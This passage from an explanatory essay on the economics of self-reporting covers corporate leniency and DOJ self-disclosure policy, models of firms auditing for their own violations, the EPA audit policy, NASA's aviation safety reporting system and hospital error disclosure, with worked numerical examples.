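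Suppose customers would win 30 from each firm once the cartel came to light. A firm that confesses alone now loses 30, while each firm still gains 4 if both stay silent. Firm A will therefore confess only if it thinks the chance that B will confess is at least two in five, rather than one in six. American law reduces this liability by sparing cooperative leniency recipients the usual triple damages, and European law limits their liability for damage caused by other members, but neither removes it entirely.

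Leniency also depends on detection by other means. If confessions take up staff who would otherwise look for cartels, and the chance of detection falls from 0.2 to 0.1, firms have more reason to stay silent and the race to confess weakens. In the United States, the chance of detection may be rising. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division opened 100 new investigations in 2025, according to Axinn's *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter, 2026 Edition* (2026). In July of that year it announced a programme of rewards for whistleblowers, and six months later the first award, of $1 million. An official also urged firms to ask for a "marker", which holds their place in the queue for leniency, before they finish investigating themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

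But American cartel fines have become very small. They totaled $1.6 million in 2025, out of $3.3 billion worldwide, according to Mondaq's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021*. One year's total depends heavily on which cases finish that year, and American executives also risk prison. Still, immunity from fines is worth little to a firm that doesn't expect a large fine.

### The US Justice Department's policy for companies

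On March 10, 2026, the US Department of Justice announced its first department-wide policy on companies that report their own crimes. It covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which keeps its own leniency programme. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a summary updated in July 2026, describes three outcomes:

- A company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly gets a declination, a formal decision not to prosecute, unless there are aggravating circumstances. It still has to give up what it gained and compensate victims.
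- A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but doesn't qualify for a declination normally gets an agreement not to prosecute. Its fine is 50% to 75% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines.
- For all other companies, prosecutors decide.

The policy built on the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of May 2025. Under that version, a report counted as voluntary only if the department didn't already know of the misconduct, the company had no existing duty to disclose it to the department, and exposure was not imminent. The company also had to report reasonably promptly. If an employee complained both to the company and to the department, the company could still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint. The 2026 version keeps that deadline but expects companies to report sooner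 where practicable, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The 2026 version also replaced a fixed 75% discount for near misses with the current range, which makes the reward harder to predict.

A declination reduces the fine to zero, but the company still loses its gain, G. If it stays silent, it keeps G unless it gets caught, when it loses G and pays a fine F. Reporting therefore pays if

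G ≤ p × (G + F)

The fine must be at least four times the gain when the probability of detection, p, is 0.2, but a fine equal to the gain is enough when p is 0.5.

The first declination under the new policy went to Balt, a French maker of medical devices. Balt allegedly paid about $602,000 in bribes to a doctor at a state-owned hospital, and it had to give up about $1.2 million, according to National Law Review's *DOJ’s New Corporate Enforcement Policy Gets Its First Real-World Test*. If Balt had a 20% chance of being caught, reporting would have saved it money only if the likely fine was at least $4.8 million. Bosch got a declination in June but agreed to pay much more than Balt, $36 million, over exports to the Chinese company Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

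These sums leave out the cost of investigating. Steptoe's *Recalibrating The Disclosure Decision* cites data showing that publicly disclosed investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials, last about 39 months and cost nearly $1.6 million a month, or about $62 million in total. Like a repair bill, this cost is certain for a company that reports and only possible for one that stays silent. If we add it to Balt's gain, the fine would need to be about $253 million to make reporting worthwhile at a detection probability of 0.2. Balt's own bill was probably much smaller, since publicly disclosed investigations tend to involve large companies. Steptoe also sells advice on whether to disclose, so it has an interest in making the decision look difficult. But Steptoe is right that forgiving the fine does little for a company whose main expense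 is lawyers.

The case of Extreme Networks, a maker of networking equipment, shows how much the timing of a self-report matters. Its Russian subsidiary had supplied a weapons manufacturer, and the company first heard allegations from a whistleblower in April 2022. It was still investigating in October when a journalist contacted it, and it reported to the Justice Department days before the story appeared. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports a criminal fine of about $488,000, forfeiture of the same amount, and a separate Treasury penalty of about $1.53 million, on sales of less than $500,000.

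An earlier report that earned a declination would have saved the company the criminal fine, about a fifth of the total. If prosecutors gave a discount within the policy's range, the full fine would have been about $1 million to $2 million. Reporting early would then have cost about $2 million and getting caught $3 million to $4 million, so reporting would have paid only if the chance of detection was above a threshold between a half and two-thirds. The true threshold was probably lower, because the Treasury also charges less for voluntary reports and a convicted company can lose its export licences or government contracts.

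The chance of detection varies greatly between offences. Steptoe considers detection nearly certain for false claims on government health programmes, historically much less likely for foreign bribery, and somewhere in between for national security cases. The same discount will therefore work much better for some offences than others. *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government began a pilot under which health companies that report false claims may pay less than half the usual fines. Halving the penalty is enough to make reporting worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 0.5, so the pilot looks well suited to health fraud. A similar offer to companies that pay bribes abroad would probably attract few reports.

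Companies that confess also have to trust prosecutors to judge their cooperation fairly. Under the 2026 policy, prosecutors must tell companies as soon as practicable whether they qualify, which reduces the uncertainty a little. Applying one policy across the Justice Department also helps. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that a memo instructs prosecutors in the new division to follow the department-wide rules.

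A larger weakness is that the discount applies only to the company, not to its managers. Prosecutors indicted two individuals in the Balt case, and the 2025 policy required a cooperating company to hand over the facts about everyone involved. A manager who took part in a crime may therefore face prison if the company reports it, and so has a strong reason to hide it from the board even if reporting is best for shareholders.

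### Offenders who plan to confess

Leniency might encourage people to offend with the intention of confessing afterwards. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model they gain nothing by this, because the charge for confessing and the expected penalty for staying silent are both 20. Leniency does encourage such offences when the charge for confessing, r, is lower than the expected penalty, p × s. If the state cuts the charge to 5, everybody who would gain between 5 and 20 from the offence will commit it and then confess.

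Full immunity for cartels looks like an extreme case of this, but only one member can have it. Suppose our two firms agree to fix prices and take turns confessing. Each pays nothing half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 50, when silence would have cost 20. Taking turns becomes cheaper than silence if the authority cuts the second firm's fine below 40, because the average then falls below 20. The same happens if the authority pays the first firm a reward of more than 60 and still fines the second 100.

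A more realistic plan is to offend, wait, and confess only if getting caught starts to look likely. In the earlier example with strong and weak evidence, this plan cut the expected cost of an offence from 20 to 12.5. The remedy is to raise the penalty for confessing as detection becomes more likely. An offender who confesses when the chance of getting caught is 35% should pay 35, and one who confesses days before a newspaper story, when the chance is perhaps 90%, should pay 90.

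By this measure, the Justice Department is too generous to companies that report at the last minute, since its discount of 50% to 75% reduces a fine of 100 to between 25 and 50. But the department also wants evidence against the people responsible, which the model doesn't include. A company that had missed its chance at a declination would have little reason to hand over that evidence if it had to pay 90 anyway.

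## Getting people to look for their own errors

Lower penalties for confessing only help people who know what they have done wrong. Firms often don't know. Finding out can take a huge amount of work, and a firm that skips it saves money. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite Occidental Petroleum's estimate that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four plants in Texas, producing 4 to 7 million pieces of data.

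### Choosing not to know

The law often punishes people more severely for violations they knew about, which gives people a reason to stay ignorant. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only in narrow circumstances. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court limited this rule to people who believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A firm that simply never orders a review falls far short of that standard.

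People also avoid unwelcome facts when no law is involved. In an experiment reported in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked participants to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. When participants could see both people's payments, 74% chose the equal split. Others saw only their own payments but could click a button to reveal the stranger's at no cost, and 44% of them didn't. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled many experiments of this kind and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others.

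The stakes in these experiments were small, and a company with a compliance department is very different from a student deciding whether to press a button. But some participants still chose not to look even though they faced no fines, so removing legal penalties probably won't be enough to get everyone to look for their own errors.

### Why a single fine fails

In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm has to search for problems before it can fix them, but the regulator is more likely to catch a firm that searches and fixes nothing than one that never searches.

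Suppose the harm costs the public 100, the search costs 10 and the repair costs 40. The regulator detects the harm with probability 0.5 if the firm has searched and 0.1 if it hasn't. The public would like the firm to search and repair, since that removes a harm of 100 at a cost of 50.

With a fine of 200, a firm that has searched expects to pay 0.5 × 200 = 100 if it doesn't repair the harm, so it repairs it. But a firm that hasn't searched expects to pay only 0.1 × 200 = 20. Searching and repairing would cost it 50, so it doesn't search, and it wouldn't even if searching were free.

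If every repair cost 40, the regulator could solve this by raising the fine above 500 for everyone. But a firm doesn't know what it will find. Suppose the repair is equally likely to cost 40 or 300, and only a search reveals which. A repair costing 300 isn't worth making to prevent a harm of 100. The firm's average costs are then:

| Fine | Not searching | Searching | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
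| 200 for everyone | 20 | 80 | Doesn't search |
| 1,000 for everyone | 100 | 180 | Doesn't search |
| 2,000 for everyone | 200 | 180 | Searches and makes both repairs |
| 200 after a search, 1,000 without one | 100 | 80 | Searches and makes only the cheap repair |

With a fine of 200, a firm that searches pays 10 for the search and then has an even chance of either a repair costing 40 or an expected fine of 100, which makes an average total of 80. With a fine of 1,000, a firm that has searched expects to pay 500 if it leaves a harm alone, so it would make even the repair that costs 300, and because it knows this, it prefers not to search. The firm searches only if the fine is above 1,800, and it is then willing to spend 300 to prevent a harm of 100.

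Pfaff and Sanchirico trace the problem to two causes. Searching raises the expected fine for harms that the firm will sensibly leave unrepaired, here from 20 to 100. The firm also undervalues the cheap repair, which saves the public 100 but saves the firm only the 20 it would have expected to pay if it hadn't searched. Removing the higher risk of being caught, which industry has mostly complained about, isn't enough. If the regulator charged the fine of 200 only for harms that were worth repairing, not searching would cost the firm 10 and searching would cost it 30.

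### Charging more for not having looked

The solution in the last row of the table sets the fine according to whether the firm searched. Write h for the harm, p₁ for the detection probability after a search and p₀ for the probability without one. The two fines are

fine after a search = h / p₁ = 100 / 0.5 = 200

fine without a search = h / p₀ = 100 / 0.1 = 1,000

The expected fine for an unrepaired harm is now 100 whether or not the firm searches, so searching no longer makes the firm worse off. The firm gains 20 by searching, the same amount as the public gains. It gets the lower fine whether or not it reports or repairs what it found, because the expected fine of 100 gives it the right incentive to repair.

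Limited liability weakens the incentive to search. If the firm is worth only 600, not searching costs it at most 60, so it again chooses not to search. The regulator could respond by cutting the fine to 100 if the firm has searched. Searching would then cost the firm 55, and it would still make the cheap repair. But it would refuse any repair that cost more than 50, including many that are worth making, and it would have less reason to prevent the harm.

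A bigger difficulty is that regulators can't easily tell whether a firm has really searched. If an audit report were enough to cut the fine from 1,000 to 200, consultants would soon sell reports that listed no violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore propose three things regulators can observe instead of the search.

### How the regulator found the violation

A firm's search for its own errors raises its risk of being caught only because the search leaves records, and regulators can often tell whether those records helped them detect an error. They could therefore reduce the penalty when a firm's own audit papers led them to the error.

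In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, the regulator catches 30% of firms that searched and 15% of firms that didn't. A revealing document plays a part in 70% of the cases against firms that searched, but only 20% of the cases against the others. For a harm of 100, the regulator should charge about 133 if it had a document and 800 if it didn't. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its own probabilities require four-thirds.) The expected fines are then equal:

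searched: 0.21 × 133 + 0.09 × 800 ≈ 100

did not search: 0.03 × 133 + 0.12 × 800 ≈ 100

The regulator needs good estimates of these probabilities. If documents helped in only half of the cases against firms that searched, those firms would expect to pay 140, and searching would again be a mistake. Firms might also plant evidence. Pfaff and Sanchirico think regulators could make such evidence costly to fake, but a memo expressing worry, left in a filing cabinet, is cheap to produce and could save a firm 667 in this example.

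### What the firm discloses

Alternatively, the regulator can charge 100 for a harm that the firm discloses and 1,000 for one that the regulator finds. In the main example, a firm that searches makes the repair if it is cheap. If the repair is expensive, the firm discloses the harm and pays 100, because silence would cost it 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 on average. Searching costs 80 on average and not searching costs 100, so the firm searches.

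This works only if the regulator can verify reports and if firms that haven't searched have nothing to report. In practice, a firm might disclose small violations to distract from large ones, or make up a moderate problem without looking.

Disclosure also saves less on inspections than it does in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where offenders already know what they did. Some firms are right not to search, because searching would probably cost more than it was worth. These firms have nothing to disclose, so the regulator still has to inspect them to keep its threat credible.

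### What the firm repaired

A regulator that finds a harm with a cheap repair can infer that the firm never looked for it, because a firm that had looked would have fixed it. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest an extra fine for such harms, which they call "inverse negligence". In the example, the fine stays at 200 for harms that are expensive to repair and rises to 1,800 for harms that are cheap to repair. Not searching then costs the firm 100 on average, more than the 80 that searching still costs.

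This reverses the usual legal principle by punishing firms for what they failed to find out instead of what they knew. It doesn't depend on honest reports, but the regulator has to know what repairs cost. If the regulator mistakes a repair costing 300 for one costing 40, a firm that has searched faces an expected fine of 900 and makes the wasteful repair. The fine of 1,800 is also more likely to exceed what a firm can pay.

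### The EPA's audit policy

The EPA's policy, which dates from 1995, combines a test for searching with requirements to disclose and repair. The EPA waives the whole punitive part of a fine, which it calls the "gravity" part, for a firm that meets nine conditions:

- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
- It wasn't already under a legal duty to do the monitoring that revealed the violation.
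- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law required.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation or heard of it from somebody else.
- It corrected the violation within 60 days, in most cases.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It hadn't had a closely related violation at the same site within three years, or a pattern of them across its sites within five.
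- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no order or settlement.
- It cooperated.

A firm that meets every condition except the one about systematic audits gets a 75% reduction. The EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that qualifies, but it can still collect the firm's economic benefit from the violation.

Some of these conditions make searching risky. The 21 days start when any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so the deadline can pass before a junior engineer's suspicion reaches the lawyers, leaving the firm with a documented violation and no discount. Because serious harm is excluded, a firm that fears the worst about its own plant has the least encouragement to look. And a firm that searches and reasonably decides against an expensive repair gets no reduction in its fine, whereas in Pfaff and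 Sanchirico's model it should pay less than a firm that never looked.

The EPA's Audit Policy still applies in 2026. Its text dates from 2000, with guidance from 2021, according to Mondaq's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*. In a December 2025 memo, the EPA's acting head of enforcement told staff to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits so that firms would "find and fix" problems (Pritzlaff, 2025, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*). But neither the policy nor the memo gives firms an enforceable right. The EPA generally honours the policy but reserves the right to depart from it, change it or withdraw it, according to the lawyer Roth (2026) in *EPA’s “Compliance First” Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*.

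The policy also needs a credible threat of detection, and people disagree about how strong that threat is now. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) counts 2,127 completed civil cases, the most in nine years, and 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that former officials credit the previous administration for the enforcement results. *Making America Polluted Again* (2026), by the watchdog group EDGI, found that enforcement fell in almost all of the agency's areas of work in 2025.

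Both accounts could be right, since completed cases partly reflect investigations that began years earlier. New inspections matter more than completed cases to a firm deciding whether to search today. In the example, if the detection probability for firms that haven't searched fell from 0.1 to 0.05, not searching would cost an expected 50 even with the fine of 1,000, and the firm would stop searching.

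### What firms disclosed

The EPA used to cite the number of disclosures under its audit policy as proof of success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that firms disclosed with those in cases the EPA brought through ordinary enforcement. The disclosures came from 137 audit policy cases from 1994 to 1999 and included about 3,400 violations.

| | Audit policy | Ordinary administrative cases |
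|---|---|---|
| Violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.7% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 |

The average fine in ordinary cases that went to court was $527,236. In one of the largest disclosures, the telephone company GTE admitted it hadn't told authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites.

A few huge disclosures make up a large share of the violations, and a fine is only a rough measure of harm. But fines were also lower for disclosed violations when the researchers compared violations of the same law, except for the Clean Air Act, which had only four disclosed violations with usable fines. The policy seems to have brought in mostly minor violations.

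The structure of the discount may explain this. Let F be the total fine, x the share of it that reflects gravity, and p the chance of detection if the firm stays silent. A firm that discloses pays only the economic benefit, F × (1 − x), while a silent firm expects to pay p × F. Disclosure therefore pays if

x > 1 − p

If the chance of detection is 0.1, a firm will disclose a violation only if the waived gravity penalty makes up more than 90% of the fine, however large the fine is. Paperwork violations often qualify, because neglecting paperwork saves a firm little money. GTE's economic benefit was $52,264, and the EPA waived a gravity penalty of $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. A factory that has put off buying expensive pollution controls has gained much more from its violation, so the waiver covers a smaller share of its fine.

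Other explanations fit the same data. Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than leaks. A firm that admits to illegal emissions gives its neighbours grounds to sue, while one that admits to a late form usually doesn't. Firms may also find serious violations, fix them and tell nobody. That would be good for the public, but it wouldn't appear in the EPA's records, so we can't measure how much firms search by counting disclosures.

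### Whether firms that disclosed got better

Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had disclosed violations with others in the same industries that had the same recent history of inspections and violations. After disclosing, facilities had 21% fewer inspections a year than the matched group. The reduction was 27% for those with clean recent records, but the researchers found none for those with recent violations.

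Compliance also seemed to improve. In the five years after disclosure, the odds that an inspection would find no violations more than doubled relative to the matched group. About 85% of inspections found none anyway, so doubling the odds would raise that share only to about 92%.

Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors might simply have been kinder to firms that had cooperated. A 2008 version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, measured abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which depend less on inspectors' attitudes. These events declined on average after facilities committed to policing themselves, but the evidence was strong only among facilities with clean records. Managers at firms that disclose may also have already decided to improve, and matching on past inspections can't rule that out.

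Research on hazardous waste is less encouraging. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford's *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (2011) found no significant long-run effect of audits on compliance among Michigan manufacturers. Stafford's earlier *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) found that facilities that disclosed hazardous waste violations were less likely to be inspected later, but the benefit was larger for facilities with poor records, the opposite of what Toffel and Short found for air pollution.

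Either way, a firm might disclose something trivial to get fewer inspections. Suppose a firm in the earlier example admits to a missing form, and its chance of being caught for anything else falls by 21%, from 0.1 to 0.079. With a fine of 1,000, it now expects to pay 79 on average if it doesn't search for more serious problems. Searching costs 80, so the firm stops looking. A regulator could prevent this by promising that disclosures won't affect how often it inspects, though it would lose one of the few rewards it can offer for free.

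Fear of inspection also seems to prompt disclosures. Toffel and Short's earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the EPA had singled them out for closer attention. This fits the model, in which a discount is worth little to a firm that doesn't expect to be caught.

### Privilege or immunity

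Many American states have passed their own laws, starting with Oregon in 1993, and some go further than the EPA's policy. An audit privilege keeps a firm's audit documents out of court, while immunity removes penalties for violations the firm discloses and corrects. By August 2001, five states had only the privilege, one had only immunity and 20 had both, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico.

The case for a privilege is that it directly addresses the extra risk that searching creates. It can also protect a firm against private lawsuits, and it lets employees write frankly about what they find. Suppose the privilege works so well that searching no longer affects the chance of detection, which stays at 0.1. A single fine of 1,000 then produces the right result, and the regulator doesn't need to know who searched. The firm's expected fine for an unrepaired harm is 100 whether or not it searches,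 so searching costs 80 and not searching costs 100.

But this depends on the high fine. If the fine stays at 200, a firm that has searched expects to pay only 20 for leaving a harm unrepaired, so it won't even make the repair that costs 40. A privilege without higher fines protects firms that know about a problem and do nothing. It can also keep evidence from people injured by the pollution, and it gives firms a reason to label every embarrassing document an audit. The EPA has condemned privilege laws as "secrecy" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that pass them.

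Supporters of immunity point out that it gets the information to the regulator and leaves the evidence available to courts. It also offers more certainty than a discretionary discount. David Dana objects that it weakens the incentive to prevent violations. This objection is serious, because a firm can put off spending on pollution controls until an audit "discovers" that it needs them. Immunity may also not be enough to make firms search. In the simple version of the example, where the repair always costs 40, a firm with complete immunity still pays 50 to search and repair, compared with 20 if it stays ignorant.

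Eric Orts and Paul Murray (1997) proposed a compromise in which firms that audit themselves under a disclosure system supervised by the EPA would receive a privilege and reduced fines. This would remove some of the secrecy, but firms would still need a reason to join.

Giving firms immunity only if they promptly fix the problem and repay the economic benefit they gained from it looks safer than a privilege, because the regulator at least learns what went wrong. A privilege would be better only if legislators also raised fines sharply, and the firms that lobby for privileges are unlikely to ask for that.

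Protection still varies widely among states. Roth reports that Mississippi and Colorado have written reduced penalties and audit privileges into law, while Alabama and Louisiana offer no protection. State protection typically doesn't stop federal enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits*. Comparing these states wouldn't settle which remedy works better, because their industries and inspection rates also differ. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested in 2000 that the EPA could try different versions of its policy in different regions or industries. To learn whether firms searched more, and not just disclosed more, the agency would also need to inspect a random sample of sites under each version.

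## Confidential reporting and immunity

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

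When a crew narrowly missed a mountain, other pilots needed to hear about the mistake, and only that crew could tell them. Fining the crew would have done little good. American aviation therefore separates learning from punishment by sending reports to an agency that cannot punish anyone.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had already tried offering immunity. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA promised not to punish pilots, controllers or others involved in near collisions they reported. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports fell dramatically after the FAA revoked this immunity, and that the agency then abandoned the scheme.

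In 1975 the FAA tried again, promising no disciplinary action for incidents reported within five days. It received no reports in six months, according to Linda Connell, a former director of the system that replaced the scheme, who was interviewed for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Safety through confidentiality*. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. In April 1976 NASA took over the scheme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, who managed the project.

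Eisenbraun puts the increase at about tenfold, which would mean that the FAA had received at least some reports. Either way, both schemes waived penalties for people who reported within five days, so sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably mattered a great deal. But pilots' and controllers' organisations had also dropped their opposition and agreed to recommend the new system to their members, so it is hard to know how much of the increase NASA's involvement explains.

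### What happens to a report

Anyone can report a hazard or a mistake, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what follows:

- NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts screen it within five working days.
- If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the reporter's name stays on it.
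- If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix the problem.
- An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
- NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and keeps no copy.
- NASA deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, then destroys the original report.

Before it waives a penalty, the FAA wants proof that the pilot filed a report, but people would not trust NASA with a permanent list of those who had admitted mistakes. Returning the strip solves this by leaving the only proof with the reporter, who needs to show it only if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way.

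NASA has no power to correct the hazards reported to it. In the first quarter it issued 130 alerts and received 108 responses, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action.

### What penalty the FAA waives

Reporters get two kinds of protection. FAA regulations forbid the agency from using a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents. This makes reporting safe but gives nobody a reason to fill in the form. So the FAA also offers a waiver in case it learns of the violation from another source. It may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

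- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of competence or qualification;
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, and the FAA has a 10% chance of finding out from somebody else. If a suspension would cost the pilot $5,000, staying silent would cost the pilot $500 on average. Reporting would spare the pilot the suspension, take perhaps $50 worth of time, and not raise the chance of detection, so the pilot should report. A company that confesses to the Justice Department, by contrast, gives up its chance of never getting caught.

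If the chance of detection is 0.5%, however, silence costs the pilot only $25 on average, so the waiver isn't worth the effort of claiming. Yet errors this unlikely to be detected may be the ones NASA most needs to hear about, because nobody else will report them. Many people do report for other reasons. Connell estimates that about 42% of reports don't involve rule violations.

### What the number of reports can show

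NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. It has received more than 2.3 million since 1976.

According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA called a surge in reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's own programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists better safety as a possible reason, along with seasonal effects and less willingness to report. A rise and a fall can both plausibly be good news, so we can't judge from the count alone whether flying has become safer.

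The number of reports is hard to interpret because it depends on both the number of incidents and the share that people report. If 8,000 incidents occur and people report half, NASA gets 4,000 reports. If incidents then fall by a quarter to 6,000 but people report 80% of them, NASA gets 4,800 reports, a fifth more than before.

The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying and on the rules. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Air traffic controllers wrote 44.5% of the reports in an early analysis that Eisenbraun cites, but 3% in February 2026. They now have a separate reporting programme, which probably explains most of the drop.

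NASA acknowledges that some groups may be more willing to report than others, and treats the number of reports about a type of event as a minimum for how often it happens. That minimum is valid only if the reports are accurate, which NASA doesn't check.

Reports are much better at revealing particular hazards than at showing how common they are. One dark night in the late 1970s, a controller near Las Vegas was guiding a pilot who had descended to 3,500 feet. The pilot became worried about the mountains and had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude, which was 4,800 feet. NASA had already heard of a similar case. It told the FAA, and those two reports were enough to get the procedure changed.

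### Which mistakes remain punishable

The conditions on the FAA's waiver resemble a broader principle called "just culture", which the psychologist James Reason set out in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Organisations that follow it don't punish honest mistakes, but they do punish reckless or deliberate misconduct, even if it causes no harm. David Marx adapted the idea for hospitals in 2001, recommending that they console people who make a slip, coach those who drift into risky shortcuts, and punish those who consciously ignore a serious risk. A common test is whether competent colleagues would have done the same in the same circumstances.

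The economic case for immunity is that penalties deter deliberate choices more than they deter slips. Forgiving slips therefore brings in more reports with little loss of deterrence. Some deterrence is lost because people choose how carefully to check their work.

The FAA follows the principle only in part, because it refuses the waiver after an accident. If two pilots make the same mistake and one has the bad luck to hit something, that pilot loses the protection. This is harsh, but investigators will examine an accident anyway, so the FAA has less need to offer a waiver to get a report.

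Someone also has to decide whether a mistake was honest. In aviation, the FAA decides this in its own cases, so pilots may fear an unfair decision. They still lose nothing by reporting, because the FAA won't see the report. A nurse who reports an error to a hospital manager has no such protection, since the manager may decide whether the nurse was reckless and whether to fire them.

### Malpractice penalties that depend on reporting

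Hospitals have reason to worry about reporting their errors. When the body that accredits American hospitals proposed that they report and analyse serious errors, the American Hospital Association urged its members not to comply, because the reports could help patients sue.

Zivin and Pfaff (2004), in *To err on humans is not benign*, apply to hospitals the design that Pfaff and Sanchirico had proposed for environmental audits, with smaller penalties for hospitals that have a reporting system. Write p for the detection probability without a reporting system and P for the higher probability with one. An error costs society s, of which the hospital already feels x because it dislikes harming patients. Detection also costs the hospital r in reputation. The penalties A, without a reporting system, and a, with one, should then satisfy

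p × (r + A) = P × (r + a) = s − x

Suppose s is 100, x is 20, r is 40, p is 0.2 and P is 0.5. The penalty should be 120 for a hospital with a reporting system and 360 for one without. Each hospital then expects to lose 80 for every error it leaves uncorrected. If the penalty were 120 for every hospital, those without a reporting system would expect to lose only 32.

Damage to reputation makes the scheme harder to apply. The hospital with a reporting system is 2.5 times as likely to get caught as the one without, but its penalty has to be a third of the other hospital's because the courts can't reduce the damage to its reputation. If that damage were more than 160, the penalty would have to be negative.

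Zivin and Pfaff also consider the case where a hospital can't observe how much effort doctors put into reporting. They suggest paying doctors according to whether the hospital's corrections work, since good reports make success more likely. This adds to the cost of a reporting system, so some hospitals wouldn't adopt one. In the example, if corrections succeed only 80% of the time, the penalties also have to rise, to 160 and 460, to keep hospitals willing to attempt corrections.

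A hospital could set up a reporting system and then make sure nobody used it. Zivin and Pfaff suggest falling back on the indirect signs of searching that Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed for firms. A more awkward problem is that malpractice penalties are largely compensation, so in the example one patient would receive 120 and another 360 for the same injury because of paperwork neither knew about. A separate fine on hospitals without reporting systems would avoid this, but a regulator would have to collect it.

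The main alternatives also have problems. Keeping reports out of court has the same drawbacks as an audit privilege, but Congress chose this approach in 2005, when it gave legal privilege to information that hospitals collect for approved patient safety organisations. Paying injured patients from a common fund, regardless of fault, would also make reporting safe, but hospitals would have less reason to prevent errors. Charging higher premiums to hospitals with more errors would restore that reason, but also the incentive to hide errors.

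### Telling patients and offering compensation

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling injured patients what its investigations had found, including its own errors, and offering compensation if its care had fallen short. If it thought the care had been reasonable, it defended itself in court.

Immediately offering compensation to an injured patient looks like a bad deal for the hospital. Suppose the injury deserves compensation of 100 and a lawsuit would cost the hospital another 60 in legal fees. Paying immediately saves the hospital money only if the patient would otherwise have had more than a 62.5% chance of suing and winning, and most patients injured by negligence never sue.

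Yet Michigan's costs fell after its disclosure program began. Allen Kachalia and colleagues examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010). New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%. Patients may sue less when a hospital is honest with them, but the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period.

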